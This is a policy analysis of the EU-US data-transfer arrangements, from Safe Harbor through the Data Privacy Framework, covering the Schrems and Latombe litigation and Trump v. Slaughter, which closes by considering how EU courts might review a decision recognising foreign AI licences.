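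In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data US agencies obtained from internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending users' data to the United States. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

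On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that a national authority must examine such a complaint, although only the Court can declare a Commission decision invalid. It then declared this one invalid. It objected to laws that give authorities general access to the content of communications, and to the lack of any legal remedy for Europeans who wanted to see or correct their data. But it annulled the decision on the narrower formal ground that the Commission had never found, with reasons, that American law actually ensured adequate protection. The Court therefore did not need to assess the privacy principles. The ruling took effect the same day.

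### Privacy Shield

The successor, Privacy Shield, followed in July 2016. It added an ombudsperson in the State Department to whom Europeans could complain, and written assurances from the US government about limits on surveillance.

The case that ended Privacy Shield began as a dispute about standard contractual clauses, a text approved by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data it receives. Facebook had told the Irish commissioner that it relied largely on these clauses, so Schrems rewrote his complaint to cover them. This time the commissioner shared some of his doubts, and in 2016 sued both Facebook and Schrems so that the Irish court would refer the matter to the Court of Justice.

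On 16 July 2020 the Court upheld the clauses and annulled Privacy Shield. Its main concern was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. An American court approves the programme each year but not the individual targets. The Court of Justice found that the law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson did not remedy this, because the official reported to the secretary of state, had no special protection against dismissal and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

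This ruling also took effect at once. The Court considered keeping Privacy Shield in force temporarily but refused, because EU law allows some transfers without a recognition decision, such as those needed to book a hotel abroad.

### What companies did without recognition

The first gap lasted nine months and the second almost three years, but data kept flowing through both. Companies mostly relied on the standard clauses, which carry most transfers from the EU to the United States anyway, according to *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, by the data law specialists Christakis, Propp and Swire. After the first judgment, Europe's data protection authorities held off enforcement until the end of January 2016. Hamburg's authority later fined three companies that had been slow to switch, including Adobe and Unilever, between €8,000 and €11,000 each.

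The authorities offered no such pause in 2020, and the clauses had become less certain. The Court had held that a company using them must check whether the law of the destination country lets the recipient keep its promises, and must add protection or stop the transfer if it does not. A contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency, so the defect that led the Court to invalidate Privacy Shield also threatened transfers under the clauses. Encryption solves the problem if the American recipient only stores the data and never holds the key. The European Data Protection Board could not think of any technical measure that would work for a cloud provider that has to process readable data, as many of the services European companies buy from American providers require. In 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian authorities found that websites using Google Analytics were transferring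 data unlawfully.

Nobody seems to have measured what this cost. The nearest figure is a 2020 forecast for a different country, Britain. Researchers at the New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated that British companies would spend £1 billion to £1.6 billion, mostly on contracts and advice, if the EU did not recognise British data protection after Brexit. They expected it to cost a small company about £10,000 and a large one about £163,000.

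Facebook came closest to having to stop its transfers. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined its parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under the clauses since the 2020 judgment, and gave it about five months to suspend them. The Commission recognised a third arrangement before that deadline, so the transfers that Schrems had complained about ten years earlier never stopped. This history is consistent with the modest effect on digital trade that Ferracane and colleagues estimated for these arrangements.

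### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026, as Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. It rests on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, wording similar to the Court's, and creates a new complaints procedure. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence first investigates the complaint. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, which despite its name is part of the Justice Department. Three judges from outside the government read the classified file, a special advocate argues for the complainant's interests, and the decision binds the agencies.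 Complainants never learn whether anyone spied on them. They receive a standard reply that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. Latombe sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity, as Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It ruled on the merits without deciding whether Latombe had the right to sue, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers*.

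Latombe argued that the review court was not independent, and that it was not a tribunal established by law because the executive had created it. The General Court looked at the guarantees rather than the kind of document that contained them, and thought them sufficient. The attorney general appoints the judges but may dismiss them only for cause, and neither the attorney general nor the agencies may interfere in their work. Latombe also objected that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court replied that the 2020 judgment required only judicial review afterwards.

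Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. Two concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and the General Court's indifference to the form of the text that created the review court. Another concerns bulk collection without prior approval, and the last challenges the president's power to update the permitted purposes of bulk collection in secret. Duball reported that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling in late November 2026.

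The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision, and the appeal is limited to points of law. The Court of Justice will therefore probably say little about what has happened in Washington since. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the framework as politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington, and events have supported that description.

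### American oversight since 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small agency that checks counterterrorism programmes, and the 2022 order relies on it to review the new complaints procedure. In January 2025 the White House told two board members to resign or face dismissal, and dismissed them when they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The dismissals left the board without a quorum, which the privacy group EPIC (2025) notes is three active members.

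A judge reinstated the two members in May 2025, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended the reinstatement. It later paused the case pending a Supreme Court ruling on the FTC. The case was apparently still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board. The agency remains open. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page names a single member, Beth Williams, who met the responsible EU commissioner in July 2026, and lists a report from the same year in which staff found the recent reforms to Section 702 good for privacy. But a staff report under one remaining member is a weaker check than the Commission relied on in 2023.

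On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the president. The Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, a statement from noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb wants the Commission to withdraw recognition in an orderly way. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, was more cautious. In a letter to the commissioner, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus noted that the Commission's decision explicitly cites the removed protection against dismissal, and asked the Commission to assess the consequences.

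People disagree about whether the ruling also undermines the review court. Christakis and colleagues argue that it doesn't. The Supreme Court limited what Congress can impose on a president, whereas the executive imposed the review court's rules on itself. Under older case law, a regulation binds the executive as long as it remains in force. The Supreme Court also left open the status of judges in such bodies and kept the rule that lower-ranking officers may have some protection from dismissal. Many people had wanted Congress to create the review court by statute, but it now seems that a statute would have been easier to attack.

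Christakis and colleagues' argument is convincing about what the Supreme Court decided, although the three had recommended this design since 2022 and have some stake in it. Their argument is less reassuring about how long the guarantees will last. Noyb objects that a president can change the order at any moment. They answer that the Justice Department can repeal its regulation only through a public procedure and with reasons. However, a president can still revoke the executive order with a signature. The Commission would at least notice, and its recognition depends on the rules staying in place.

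Both governments defend the framework. At a conference in November 2026, Alex Greenstein, who runs it for the US Commerce Department, said that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints reach it because companies, dispute bodies and arbitrators deal with them first. That is probably true, but EU law requires an independent authority even if people rarely need one. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

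Schrems is preparing a challenge based on *Slaughter* that could be more dangerous to the framework than Latombe's. If the case reaches the Court of Justice through a national authority and a national court, as his first two did, the judges can consider events after July 2023. The Court held in 2015 that when it reviews an adequacy decision, it must take account of what has happened since the Commission adopted it.

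### Did the judgments change anything in the United States?

On one view, the Court enforced the legal standard for recognition, protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own, when neither government would. The Commission left Safe Harbor in place for 15 years and defended both it and Privacy Shield in court. After each defeat, the United States offered more. Europeans had no remedy against surveillance under Safe Harbor. Under Privacy Shield they could complain to a State Department official without binding powers, and they can now go to a panel whose decisions bind the agencies. The 2022 order also protects data sent under standard contractual clauses, so its benefits extend well beyond the companies in the framework.

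On the other view, the Court made recognition unstable and left American surveillance much as it was. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024, when it also required more kinds of companies to cooperate. The authority lapsed in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any European judgment. ABC News' *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) attributes the lapse to senators' distrust of the acting director of national intelligence. American critics add that the EU holds the United States to a standard its own members' intelligence services might fail, since national security is largely outside EU law.

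The first view is right about remedies and the second about how much data the agencies collect. The 2022 order formally restricts collection, but outsiders cannot tell whether agencies now collect less, and the board meant to check has no quorum. The costs fell mainly on companies that had no influence over surveillance. Still, the instability came partly from the Commission, which twice recognised arrangements despite flaws that its own expert advisers had pointed out. An accepting state that met its legal standard the first time would be less likely to have its decision annulled.

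### What a court could do with an AI recognition decision

Nobody can yet challenge a decision to recognise foreign AI licences, because no such decision exists. The data cases allow only inferences about what would happen if one were challenged.

It is unclear who could sue. Schrems had a personal right to data protection and a national authority that had to handle his complaint. Someone who fears that a foreign-licensed model will help criminals attack the water supply shares that risk with everyone else, and courts often turn such plaintiffs away. American federal courts require a concrete injury, which is one reason the United States built its review court outside the ordinary judiciary. In the EU, the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, so a worried citizen would have no national regulator to complain to first. A member state could sue within two months of the decision.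 A European developer that had passed a stricter review at home might also sue for commercial reasons, which would not weaken its evidence.

Judges would find AI evidence harder to assess than surveillance law. In the second Schrems case, the Irish High Court spent weeks hearing experts explain American statutes, but judges are trained to interpret law. Few could say whether 300 attempts at a laboratory task are enough. On technical questions, EU courts usually check only whether the authority made an obvious mistake, had complete and accurate evidence and explained its conclusion. This test can still be demanding. In a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, an EU court held that institutions departing from their scientific committee's opinion must give reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. Safe Harbor was struck down because a necessary finding was missing. A court could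 similarly annul recognition of an AI regime if the decision never addressed biological weapons, and the judges wouldn't need to know how to test for that risk. They would be much less likely to overrule a regulator on where to set the threshold.

Secrecy would limit review further. Schrems could describe American surveillance only because Snowden had leaked documents about it. If an accepting state relied on classified tests, as it would have to with the current American framework, a plaintiff might not know what to challenge. Some courts can read secret evidence without showing it to the other side, but the home state would have to agree to hand it over, and it is unlikely to give a foreign court a list of the cyberattacks a model can carry out. Without the evidence, the judges would have to trust the government or annul the decision. Many national courts would defer, especially if ministers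 invoked national security. The EU courts have been less willing to defer in cases about individual rights, but a case about a model's safety may not count as one.

The biggest difference from data protection is that developers may have no quick fallback. A company that lost Privacy Shield could sign a contract within days. If the accepting state requires a licence, a contract between a developer and a hospital cannot replace it, so the developer would have to apply for a full local review. If that took four months, the hospital would have to switch the model off or use it unlawfully in the meantime.

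A court could soften this by keeping the decision in force for a limited period, as EU law allows. The Court refused to do this in 2020 because other legal routes remained open, and for AI there might be none. The legislature could also provide a temporary licence for models already in use, on condition that the developer immediately hands over its complete test files. Whether that is sensible depends on why recognition failed. Christakis and colleagues make a similar distinction for data. If the Court annulled the framework because the FTC is no longer independent, the standard clauses would still work, but a finding against American surveillance would threaten them as well. For AI, a local review can make up for a home regulator that tested too little. It would help much less if the court had found that the home government can secretly order changes to the model, because the developer could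 receive such an order after passing the review.
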